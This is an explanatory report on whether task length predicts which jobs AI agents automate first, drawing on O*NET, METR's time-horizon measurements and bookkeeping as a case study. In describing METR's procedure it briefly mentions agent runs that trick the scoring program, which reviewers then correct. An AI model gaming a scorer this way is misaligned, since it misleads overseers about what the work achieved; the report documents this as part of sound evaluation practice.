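# Task length as a predictor of which jobs AI agents automate first

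## The prediction and what it would take to test it

AI agents are AI models that use tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each step. They finish short tasks more often than long ones, where length is the time a competent person needs to do the task once without AI. Agents should therefore take over jobs made of short, separable tasks before jobs made of long, connected ones. Predicting when this will happen also requires an assumption about how fast agents improve.

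### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labour economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a plumber, who fixes pipes but also estimates costs, orders supplies and explains the problem to the customer. This matters because technology tends to take over tasks without eliminating the job. A review of automation forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI cites secretaries and software engineers, whose occupations still exist even though technology has dramatically changed their work.

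The standard catalogue of these bundles is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study that matches agent configurations on GitHub to occupations, counts 18,797 task statements in the 2025 release. This report uses bookkeepers as its example from here on. O*NET lists 28 tasks for them under *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Some look short, like matching an order form with an invoice. Others, like preparing a trial balance, depend on many earlier entries being correct. A few, such as banking cash, are physical.

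O*NET doesn't record how long a task takes. Its *Task Ratings* cover importance, relevance and frequency, and its *Task Categories* list seven coarse steps for frequency, including "more than monthly" and "several times daily". The prediction depends on task length, which is missing from the source nearly everyone uses, so researchers have to supply it themselves.

Measuring task length also requires a rule for what counts as one task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do unaided, counts only coherent units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, a bookkeeper who codes invoices all day is repeating a task of a minute or two, and a firm could give each invoice to a different agent.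 Closing a company's books month after month is one long task, because each month starts from the balances the last one left, including any errors. Penrose Labs, a New York research team, built a benchmark for this job, called AccountingBench, from a year of a real business's finances. The popular models of 2025 failed it, as Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports. Those models are old now, but the benchmark is still a good example of long, connected office work.

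The occupation includes jobs at both extremes, though official statistics give them a single code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, distinguishes "full-charge" bookkeepers, who maintain an organisation's entire accounts, from accounting clerks, who typically work in larger companies and handle specific tasks such as accounts payable. If the prediction is right, AI agents will automate the accounts payable clerk's job well before the full-charge bookkeeper's.

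### Exposure, automation and displacement

People often run these three together, and a good deal of public alarm comes from doing so.

Exposure is a score for how much of a task or job AI could do or speed up. The best-known figures come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. According to Imas in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, they counted a task as directly exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes a person by at least half. About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and roughly 19% had half or more. Neither number is a forecast of job loss. If a language model lets a bookkeeper draft payment reminders in half the time, that task is exposed even though she still sends the reminders.

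Automation means that AI does the task and no person completes it. For example, an agent matches an invoice and records it. Displacement means that employment or hiring falls as a result.

Imas gives two reasons why automation can happen without displacement. First, if cheaper bookkeeping leads firms to buy much more of it, they may need as many bookkeepers as before, or more. Second, if software takes over one of a job's twenty tasks, somebody still has to do the other nineteen, and the employer saves little. The saving comes when software takes over the last task, so firms have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. For this reason, Imas worries more about truck driving than management consulting, although consulting scores far higher on exposure.

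*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations in which computers took over many routine tasks. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average real wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The paper's explanation is that computers took over the simpler tasks in bookkeeping, leaving problem-solving that fewer people could do, and the harder tasks in inventory work, leaving counting and stocking that almost anyone could do. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of bookkeepers may instead have fallen because higher productivity saturated the demand for bookkeeping. Under either explanation, knowing that software took over routine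 tasks in both jobs would not have been enough to predict which one would shrink.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that bookkeeping jobs will fall a further 6%, from 1,532,400 in 2025 to 1,446,800 in 2035, and attributes the decline to software. (Its headcount uses different data from Autor and Thompson's, so the two series are not directly comparable.) It also expects about 144,100 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. An occupation with that much turnover can shrink without layoffs, so displacement may first appear as fewer advertised jobs.

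### Where the idea came from

For most of the past two decades, economists sorted jobs by criteria other than task length. In the most influential scheme, published in 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace routine work, which follows explicit rules, and complement the rest. In 2013, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could fully take over, then extrapolated to the others using nine O*NET skill variables related to perception, creativity and social intelligence. Their estimate that about half of US employment was at high risk became widely known. Epoch AI notes in its review that AI later began to handle tasks the 2003 scheme had classed as non-routine. It also found remarkably little agreement among the various measures.

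Task length is a different measure from skill or routineness. Reading a single X-ray requires years of training but may take only a few minutes. Getting a shelf put up requires no credentials, but as Benjamin Todd observes in an essay on METR's work, someone has to choose a design, hire a contractor, agree a price and check the result. Ranking tasks by length implies that agents will automate the X-ray reading first, while ranking them by skill implies the opposite order.

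In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed rating AI by human time. He suggested asking for what length of time *t* a system beats most human experts who have time *t* to do a task, instead of asking whether it is "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). His scale ran from one second (trivia, recognising objects) to one year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) credits Ngo with the idea and notes similar concepts in 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra.

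Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI agents on 170 such tasks. They then worked out each agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025, doubling about every seven months in between. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (19 March 2025), said that two to four more years of the same trend would bring agents capable of many week-long tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

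Others extended this work to occupations. *Sequential coherence a bottleneck in automation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an important reason AI has not automated more professions is its inability to act coherently over long periods. Todd similarly argues that knowledge work has survived because most valuable work "isn't composed of well-defined, hour-long tasks".

### Five links

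To get from a software benchmark to the fate of bookkeepers, five things have to be true.

1. Researchers can measure how long work tasks take.
2. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer.
3. This holds outside software.
4. Jobs differ enough in task length for a ranking to mean something.
5. The ranking matches where firms deploy agents and, in time, what happens to employment.

Task length is hard to measure, not only because O*NET doesn't record it but also because it depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A bookkeeper who has kept one firm's accounts for ten years will also reconcile them much faster than a temp. Because task lengths range from seconds to months, a ranking can still hold up despite large random errors. But the first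 link fails if estimates are consistently too long for some occupations and too short for others, or if independent estimates of the same task differ as much as the lengths of different tasks do.

The second link has the best evidence so far. In METR's data, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success across tasks. Length predicts the results of individual agents less well. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something besides length separates those tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", which covers things like changing environments and limited resources, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Length may be mostly a stand-in for some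 such trait. If it is, success rates should stop falling with length once that trait is held fixed.

Most of the doubt concerns the third link. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* objects that METR's tasks come from areas where current models are especially proficient. METR largely agrees. It acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that the people it times know little about the project beforehand, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. That variation alone could undermine the prediction. If agents could handle ten-hour tasks in software but only ten-minute tasks in bookkeeping, the field of work would determine which jobs were automated first, and length would only predict the order of tasks within each field.

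A second danger is that, outside software, success rates fall too little with task length to predict which jobs are automated first. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers graded AI output on tasks from many occupations, found that making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by 0.27. That would take a model from 50% to about 43%. In METR's software tasks, agents reach 80% success only on tasks about five times shorter than those they complete half the time, which implies a drop of roughly 2 for a tenfold longer task, or from 50% to about 12%. The two studies grade very different things, so their methods may explain some of the gap. If the gap is real, a long task like a bookkeeper's year-end close is only slightly less exposed to automation than a short one like an invoice.

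The fourth link might fail if most office jobs are like the bookkeeper's, with tasks that take anywhere from minutes to weeks, because their average task lengths would then be similar. Ngo's scale gives some support for this, since it puts most tasks in white-collar jobs at the one-hour mark. Testing this means comparing the spread of task lengths between occupations with the spread within them, weighting each task by its time share, the fraction of the working week it fills. If the spread within occupations is much larger, ranking jobs would not be useful, though ranking tasks might be.

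The fifth link can be tested against real outcomes, and one already seems to conflict with the prediction. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write them even though agents have hour-long horizons. Epoch AI accepts that underuse explains some of this but puts more weight on limits in what the models can do. Todd does not discuss emails, but his general point that real jobs include working out what needs doing and coordinating with colleagues suggests that writing an email is only part of a longer task. That may well be right, but researchers have to fix the task lengths before they look at the outcomes. Otherwise, anyone can rescue the prediction by declaring afterward that a short task people still do was really part of a long one.

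Deployment is a fairer test of the prediction than employment, because a ranking that predicted deployment well and employment badly would still be right about automation. If firms put agents mainly into jobs with long, connected tasks, or spread them without regard to task length, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. Employment is harder to interpret because it moved in opposite directions for bookkeepers and inventory clerks under the same technology. Mertens, who co-wrote *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, told MIT Sloan that work is more likely to be "reorganized between humans and AI" than whole occupations are to vanish.

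Task length would also have to predict automation better than the older measures do. Bookkeepers are a poor test case because the routine-work view also predicts their decline, and software had been reducing their numbers for decades before anyone measured a time horizon. A test of the two views would need to look at occupations with short tasks that require expertise and occupations with long tasks that require little training.

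## Measuring how long work tasks take

The length of a work task can mean the working time needed to do it once, the share of a worker's week it fills, or the time that passes between start and finish. For example, a bookkeeper might spend forty minutes reconciling a bank account. If she does six reconciliations a week, they fill about a tenth of her working time. When the bank is slow to answer a query, three days can pass between starting a reconciliation and finishing it.

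### Length, time share and calendar time

A task might take forty minutes each time it is done, fill a tenth of a worker's week in total, and be finished three days after it is assigned. The forty minutes is the task length, and the prediction depends on it because an agent's time horizon is also expressed as a task length. The tenth of a week is the time share, the portion of the job that would go if agents took over the task. The three days is calendar time, which is mostly spent waiting for other people.

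A task's share of working time is its length multiplied by its frequency, so a short task and a long one can have the same share. Suppose a receptionist answers 80 three-minute calls a day, and an author spends four hours a day for fifteen days writing a chapter. Both tasks fill four hours a day, but the chapter takes sixty hours in total, 1,200 times as long as one call. If task length predicts the order of automation, agents will answer calls well before they write chapters, yet a table of time shares would show the two tasks as equal.

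Measuring a task's length also requires deciding what counts as one instance of it. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) treats the third chapter of a particular novel as one instance of writing prose. Under METR's rule, the whole novel might be a single task, since the third chapter has to fit the first two. Task lengths from the two sources are therefore not always comparable.

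O*NET records how often workers do a task, but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) explain in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* that the O*NET survey asks workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it.

### Asking workers, or timing them

Researchers can ask workers how long their tasks take, but official surveys provide little of this information. Eurostat's *Explanatory notes AHM 2022*, written for a special module of the EU labour force survey, cover a question about the share of working time people spend on digital devices, not the length of each task. The American Time Use Survey covers people's whole day, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that its categories are too coarse to separate one work task from another. The workers in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* did give durations for individual tasks.

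People are not especially good at estimating how long tasks take. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) used 1,000 software tickets from open-source projects to compare developers' advance estimates with the time they later recorded. The rank correlation between the two was 0.50, where 1 would mean that the estimates put the tickets in exactly the right order and 0 that they were no help in ordering them. These developers knew the code and had seen similar tickets before. A bookkeeper may well estimate a task she does every day more accurately than a developer forecasts a new one, but this comparison doesn't test that.

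Timing people is more accurate but much more expensive. Timing five workers on each of O*NET's 18,796 tasks would take about 94,000 sessions, some lasting weeks. The results would also depend on whom the researchers timed, as METR found with its outside contractors.

### Asking a language model for hours

Tamkin and McCrory estimated task length mainly by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, review 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users. For each one, they asked it how many hours a competent professional would need to do the same work, given the right skills, background information and tools. They then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median estimate for each task. The average estimate per conversation was 1.4 hours. The estimates were 2.0 hours for management tasks, 1.8 for legal tasks, and 0.3 to 0.5 for food preparation, repair and transport tasks.

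Claude estimated time shares from a separate prompt, containing only an occupation's title and task list and requiring an estimate of the weekly hours spent on each task. It estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Both sets of figures start as hours and come from the same publication, so they are easy to confuse.

Rewording the prompt changed Claude's estimates of task length little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, but this consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. For the 1,000 software tickets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated times from only a title and a description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the tracked times, which Anthropic describes as only slightly worse than the developers' 0.50. The gap is wider on the logarithm of hours, where the correlations were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers.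 The logarithm is the better test here because work tasks range from minutes to weeks. Claude also overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones. Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor, so current models may do better still.

A more serious problem for predicting automation from these lengths is that people bring Claude work they expect it to manage. A bookkeeper with a two-day job might ask for help with only a ten-minute part of it, such as two columns that don't match, and the conversation would count as ten minutes. The lengths therefore partly reflect what Claude could do in 2025, so using them to test whether length limits AI would be close to circular. The figures also leave out physical work, and a single conversation can cover several O*NET tasks.

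METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) follows Anthropic in dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. If the model overestimates how long short tasks take, that ratio will be too high for those tasks.

### Asking a language model only for an order

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also asked a model how many hours tasks take. When they multiplied its answers by O*NET's task frequencies, the totals exceeded the hours people actually work. They switched to the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer, and applied this method to each of 876 occupations.

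1. Convert the frequencies to counts per day. "Hourly or more" becomes 7, "several times daily" becomes 2 and "daily" becomes 1. Rarer steps become fractions, which depend on the hours and weeks that people in the occupation work. Workers who never do the task count as 0. The average across workers is the task's frequency.
2. Compare every pair of tasks in the occupation. GPT-5.2 picks the one that takes longer for a single instance, or answers "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discard those two answers, along with any choice to which the model gave a probability below 70%.
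3. Turn the comparisons into a ranking. Copeland's method, borrowed from voting theory, orders the tasks by their head-to-head results, so it still works if the model contradicts itself.
4. Set a budget. Length times frequency, added up over all the tasks, has to equal 7 hours a day. The eighth hour is for breaks and for work that O*NET doesn't list.
5. Solve for the lengths. Each task must be longer than the one ranked below it by at least a fixed margin. Many sets of lengths can satisfy these rules, so a linear program (a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints of this kind) picks the set with the widest gap between the longest task and the shortest.

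The problem can be solved by hand for an invented bookkeeper with only three tasks. Each day she matches 7 invoices, answers 2 supplier queries, and reconciles the bank transactions once. The ranking puts reconciling first, then queries, then matching, with a margin of half an hour to keep the sums easy. The task lengths, in hours, are *m* for matching, *q* for a query and *r* for reconciling.

- Budget: 7*m* + 2*q* + *r* = 7
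- Ranking: *q* ≥ *m* + 0.5 and *r* ≥ *q* + 0.5, with no length below zero
- Goal: make *r* − *m* as large as possible

The budget gives *r* = 7 − 7*m* − 2*q*, so the gap *r* − *m* equals 7 − 8*m* − 2*q*. Raising either *m* or *q* shrinks the gap, so both should take the smallest values the rules allow. Those are *m* = 0 and *q* = 0.5, which give *r* = 6.

The arithmetic is right, although the resulting working day is strange, with seven invoices matched in zero time and six hours of reconciling. When the full ranking is applied, this goal always sets the shortest task to zero, spaces the others by the margin, and gives all the remaining time to the longest.

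Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried the goal of dividing the day as evenly as possible among tasks, by raising the smallest daily total. The invented bookkeeper then spends a third of the seven hours on each task.

| Task | Times a day | Length with the widest gap | Length with the most even day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice | 7 | 0 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Answering a query | 2 | 30 minutes | 70 minutes |
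| Reconciling transactions | 1 | 360 minutes | 140 minutes |

Both solutions obey the same ranking and the same budget, so the rules barely constrain the hours in a job with three tasks. Real occupations have more tasks, and every task needs its margin, which leaves less room for solutions to differ. To measure how much they can differ, the researchers searched for permitted solutions far from their own. They defined distance as the square root of the sum of squared differences in each task's daily hours. The farthest solution they found was 1.5 hours away in the average occupation and 6.05 hours away in the worst. The two solutions in the table are about 4.5 hours apart.

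For 64% of occupations, the rules contradicted each other until the researchers dropped the ranking constraint on at least one task, starting with the shortest. The choice of goal made little difference to their conclusions about AI exposure, which is reassuring about the time shares but less so about the task lengths. When the margins use up most of the day, the lengths come out in nearly even steps of a size the researchers chose. The method can therefore show that a year-end close takes longer than an invoice, but not reliably how many times longer.

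Ranking jobs by task length is harder still, because it requires comparing tasks across occupations, and GPT-5.2 only compared tasks within the same occupation. It never compared a lawyer's brief with a bookkeeper's invoice, for example. Any difference in length between occupations therefore comes from the frequencies, the budget and the margin.

### Checking the order

To test the method's ranking, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited full-time workers in five occupations and had them compare pairs of tasks from their own jobs. They combined the answers into one ranking per occupation and compared each with the method's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. A tau of 0.50 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs, and 0.66 means they agree on 83%.

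| Occupation | Method against the workers' combined ranking | Average worker against the combined ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The method's rankings match the workers' rankings about as well as the workers' match each other. That's a good result for a ranking that cost $250 to produce for all 876 occupations. The comparison slightly inflates the workers' agreement, since each worker's own answers are part of the combined ranking. But there were only 10 or 11 workers per occupation, and the result for customer service narrowly missed statistical significance. All five occupations tested are office jobs, so nobody has checked the order for nurses or roofers. The test also covers only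 the order of tasks within a job, not the hours they take.

The only check across occupations is a comparison with Tamkin and McCrory's figures, which gives rank correlations of 0.54 for task length and 0.55 for time share. The task-length correlation is well above chance, but many tasks are still long in one source and short in the other.

Even the correlation of 0.54 may overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers tried cut-offs of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for discarding uncertain answers, and chose 70% partly because it gave the highest correlation with Tamkin and McCrory's estimates. Both sets of task lengths also come from language models, which may have learned the same misconceptions about jobs from similar text. Timing a few hundred tasks across a range of occupations would be a better test than another comparison between models.

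### Assuming that every task is equally long

Bouquet and Sheffi assume that all tasks within a job take equally long, so each task's share of work time depends only on how often it is done. They convert O*NET's frequency categories into yearly counts, from 1 for "yearly or less" to 2,080 for "hourly or more", and divide each task's count by the job's total. On this basis, the top three tasks take up about 31% of the average occupation's work.

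The invented bookkeeper's results depend heavily on the assumption. Her yearly counts would be 2,080 invoices, 780 queries and 260 reconciliations, so matching invoices would fill 67% of her time. In the two solutions above, that task filled either none of her time or a third of it.

Bouquet and Sheffi test their assumption by making all non-routine tasks longer than routine ones. The original shares explain 86% of the variation in the new ones if non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% if they take five times as long. They argue that task lengths are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, while the frequency weights differ by up to 2,080 to one. Ten to one looks far too low for bookkeeping, where coding an invoice takes a minute or two and a year-end close takes days. The test also lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same factor, so it can't show what happens when the rarest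 tasks are the longest. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their measure may give too little weight to rare, long "deep work".

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found hardly any relation between task frequency and their own time shares. The two rankings were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those the average correlation was negative (−0.32). However, their linear program gives spare time to the longest task, so it was likely to disagree with a measure that gives more weight to frequent tasks. The true time shares are probably somewhere between the two. The choice matters because time weights change which occupations look most exposed to AI. Assuming that all tasks take equally long can't test the prediction, because the prediction is about differences in task length.

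### Older measures

Labour researchers were asking about short tasks decades before AI agents existed. In its European Working Conditions Survey, the EU agency Eurofound asks workers whether their job involves "short repetitive tasks" of less than one minute, and of less than ten. Interviewers using the 2015 questionnaire (Eurofound, 2023) were to explain, if necessary, that this means tasks and not movements such as clicking a mouse. Eurofound's *Changes over time* (2015) reports that 40% of workers did repetitive tasks of under ten minutes in 2010, down from 51% twenty years earlier. Some of that fall may come from the survey's expansion as the EU grew from 12 countries to 27. The share of workers doing repetitive tasks of under a minute was 27% in both 2000 and 2010.

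These data on task length come from real workers, which is unusual. But the answers are only yes or no, so someone who spends ten minutes a day stamping letters counts the same as someone who does it all day. The question also combines shortness with repetition, so a radiologist who reads a different X-ray every five minutes might reasonably say no. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* uses short repetitive tasks as part of an index of repetitiveness, alongside monotony and repeated hand or arm movements. The answers are therefore a poor way to separate the effect of task length from the effect of routine.

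O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, according to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2021). The Dictionary sometimes comes up as another source because it has a rating for "short-cycle work", but it is less promising. Its ratings describe what an occupation requires of a worker, according to SkillTRAN's *Frequency Counts*, a guide to them. Such a rating could flag a job with short cycles, but it wouldn't give the length of a cycle in minutes.

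In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Elliott Jaques came closer to the modern idea by proposing to grade jobs by their "time-span of discretion", roughly the longest period over which someone has to use their own judgement before a superior can tell whether they did well. Jaques measured this in calendar time, so a manager in charge of a two-year project has a two-year time-span even if she spends only an hour a week on it. He also graded each job by its longest task, so a full-charge bookkeeper's score would depend on the year-end close rather than the thousands of invoices before it.

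### Common errors and how to spot them

The easiest mistake is to treat a task's share of working time as its length. The sign of this mistake is a list of "long" tasks full of things people do all day in small pieces, such as answering the phone.

Workers may also report the time for a batch when the researcher wants the time for one instance. Someone asked about "processing invoices" may think of a whole morning spent on them. The answers then cluster around two values, such as two minutes and three hours, and the average is close to neither. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guarded against this by teaching people what a single instance is and giving them eight practice questions with obvious answers. After this and other quality checks, they kept 52 of 86 recruits.

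Task lengths that include waiting time add up to impossibly long days. Multiplying each task's length by its daily frequency and adding up the results should give roughly one working day. A total of fifteen hours means something is wrong, and the cause could be waiting time, overlapping tasks or overestimation. A method that fixes the total at seven hours will always pass this test, so its errors appear elsewhere, as task lengths of zero or as ranking rules that the researchers have to drop.

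Compressed estimates, which rise more slowly than the real durations, are harder to notice because the order of tasks can still look sensible. Detecting them requires comparing them with timed work. Compression makes jobs look more alike in length than they are, and could lead someone to conclude that ranking them by length is pointless.

Multiplying a task's average length by its average frequency can overstate how much time workers spend on it, even when every individual figure is right. Suppose one clerk processes 60 invoices a day at two minutes each, and another processes 20 at six minutes each. Both spend two hours a day on invoices. But their average length is four minutes and their average count is 40, which multiply to two hours and forty minutes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that their method could overstate time shares in this way. Detecting the error requires data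 on both length and frequency for each worker, and nobody has collected such data on a scale close to O*NET's.

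## Measuring the longest task an agent can finish

An invoice takes two minutes and a year-end close takes days, but these times help predict automation only if agents can be measured on the same scale. METR's time horizon is such a measure. The statistics behind it are standard, and most of the disputes are about which tasks METR uses and which people it times.

### From tasks to a horizon

METR's procedure has five steps.

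1. Choose the tasks. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with full instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Time people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It drops failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so a two-hour attempt and an eight-hour attempt make a four-hour task.
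3. Run the agent. METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its loop of actions, and adjusts the set-up on a small practice set. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs where the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct the scores.
4. Fit a curve. Logistic regression finds the S-shaped curve that best relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. Some tasks are close relatives of one another, so METR gives members of large families less weight, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).
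5. Read off the horizons, which are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve uses the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of success. At 50% the log-odds are 0. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length *t* rises:

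ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *t*

The slope *b* is negative, and *a* is the log-odds of success on a task of length 1. Substituting the two horizons into the formula gives two equations.

- 50% horizon: 0 = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *h*₅₀
- 80% horizon: 1.386 = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *h*₈₀

Subtracting the top equation from the bottom one removes *a* and leaves 1.386 = *b*(log₁₀ *h*₈₀ − log₁₀ *h*₅₀). Because *b* is negative, this is the same as:

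log₁₀(*h*₅₀/*h*₈₀) = 1.386/|*b*|

The gap between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope. (METR uses base-2 logarithms, so its own coefficient is 3.32 times smaller than *b*.)

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons is 10.3, whose logarithm is 1.01, so the slope is −1.37. In METR's 2025 paper, the 50% horizon was five times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of about −2. The table shows how this difference in slope affects two agents that both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

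| Task length | Success with slope −1.37 | Success with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 98% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 83% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 26% |

The agent with the flatter curve is less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on long ones. If the slope were −0.27, as in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the 80% horizon would be more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and reporting only one of them would be nearly useless.

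The difference between −1.37 and −2 is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. With the 80% horizon held at 70 minutes, the two ends of that interval imply slopes of −2.1 and −0.8. There is also some evidence against giving each agent its own slope. Alexander Barry, in a research note for METR, found that a single slope shared by all agents predicted unseen results better, and Nguyen and Fithian got the same result on 11 of their 12 measures. With a shared slope, every agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by the same factor.

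Employers will often want a success rate above 80%. Replacing 1.386 with ln 99 (4.595) in the same algebra gives a 99% horizon. This is about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6, and about three and a half minutes for an agent with the same 12-hour horizon and a slope of −2. Neither figure deserves much trust. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones. One broken task in a hundred would limit a perfect agent to 99%.

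Success also depends on features of a task other than its length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an agent's chance of success depended only on length, its repeated runs at the same task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83% of the time. An employer whose agent fails at a task therefore shouldn't expect much from running it again, but can learn a lot from a few trials about which tasks are safe to hand over.

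### Where the measurements stand

By early 2026, the best agents succeeded at most of METR's tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* had already raised the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. When an agent passes nearly every task, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a few of the hardest ones, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

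The new suite also changed the measured horizons of existing models. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR explains that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Its move to a new testing platform had less effect. On the original tasks, the move changed o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, all within the original confidence intervals.

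METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The main findings are that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

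A horizon of one working week is about 40 hours, presumably at a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is still about ten times shorter, it would be around four hours. In January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

METR's original chart showed task length doubling every seven months, though press accounts of the update give the original figure as four. Four months is close to the 131 days that *Time Horizon 1.1* gave for models since 2023. A change from four months to 3.6 is a much smaller acceleration than a change from seven.

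Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the results didn't surprise him. Both tasks require judgement and have no answer a program can check. A week-long horizon in software evidently doesn't carry over to all the work METR's staff do, and the causes of the failures may have little to do with task length.

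### Whose hours

METR says its task lengths likely overestimate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job because the people it times are new to the project. This complicates comparing a horizon with the task lengths in the previous section, many of which assume a worker who already knows the background.

Suppose a bookkeeper reconciles a familiar account in two hours, and a newcomer would need ten. That fivefold gap is at the low end of what METR found when it compared contractors with the people who maintained its code. If bookkeeping followed Opus 4.6's software curve, using the bookkeeper's two hours would put the agent's chance of success at 74%. The correct figure is 53%, because METR's scale is based on the newcomer's ten hours. The error would be largest in jobs that depend on years of knowing one firm or client, so it could change the predicted order in which jobs are automated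 as well as the predicted dates.

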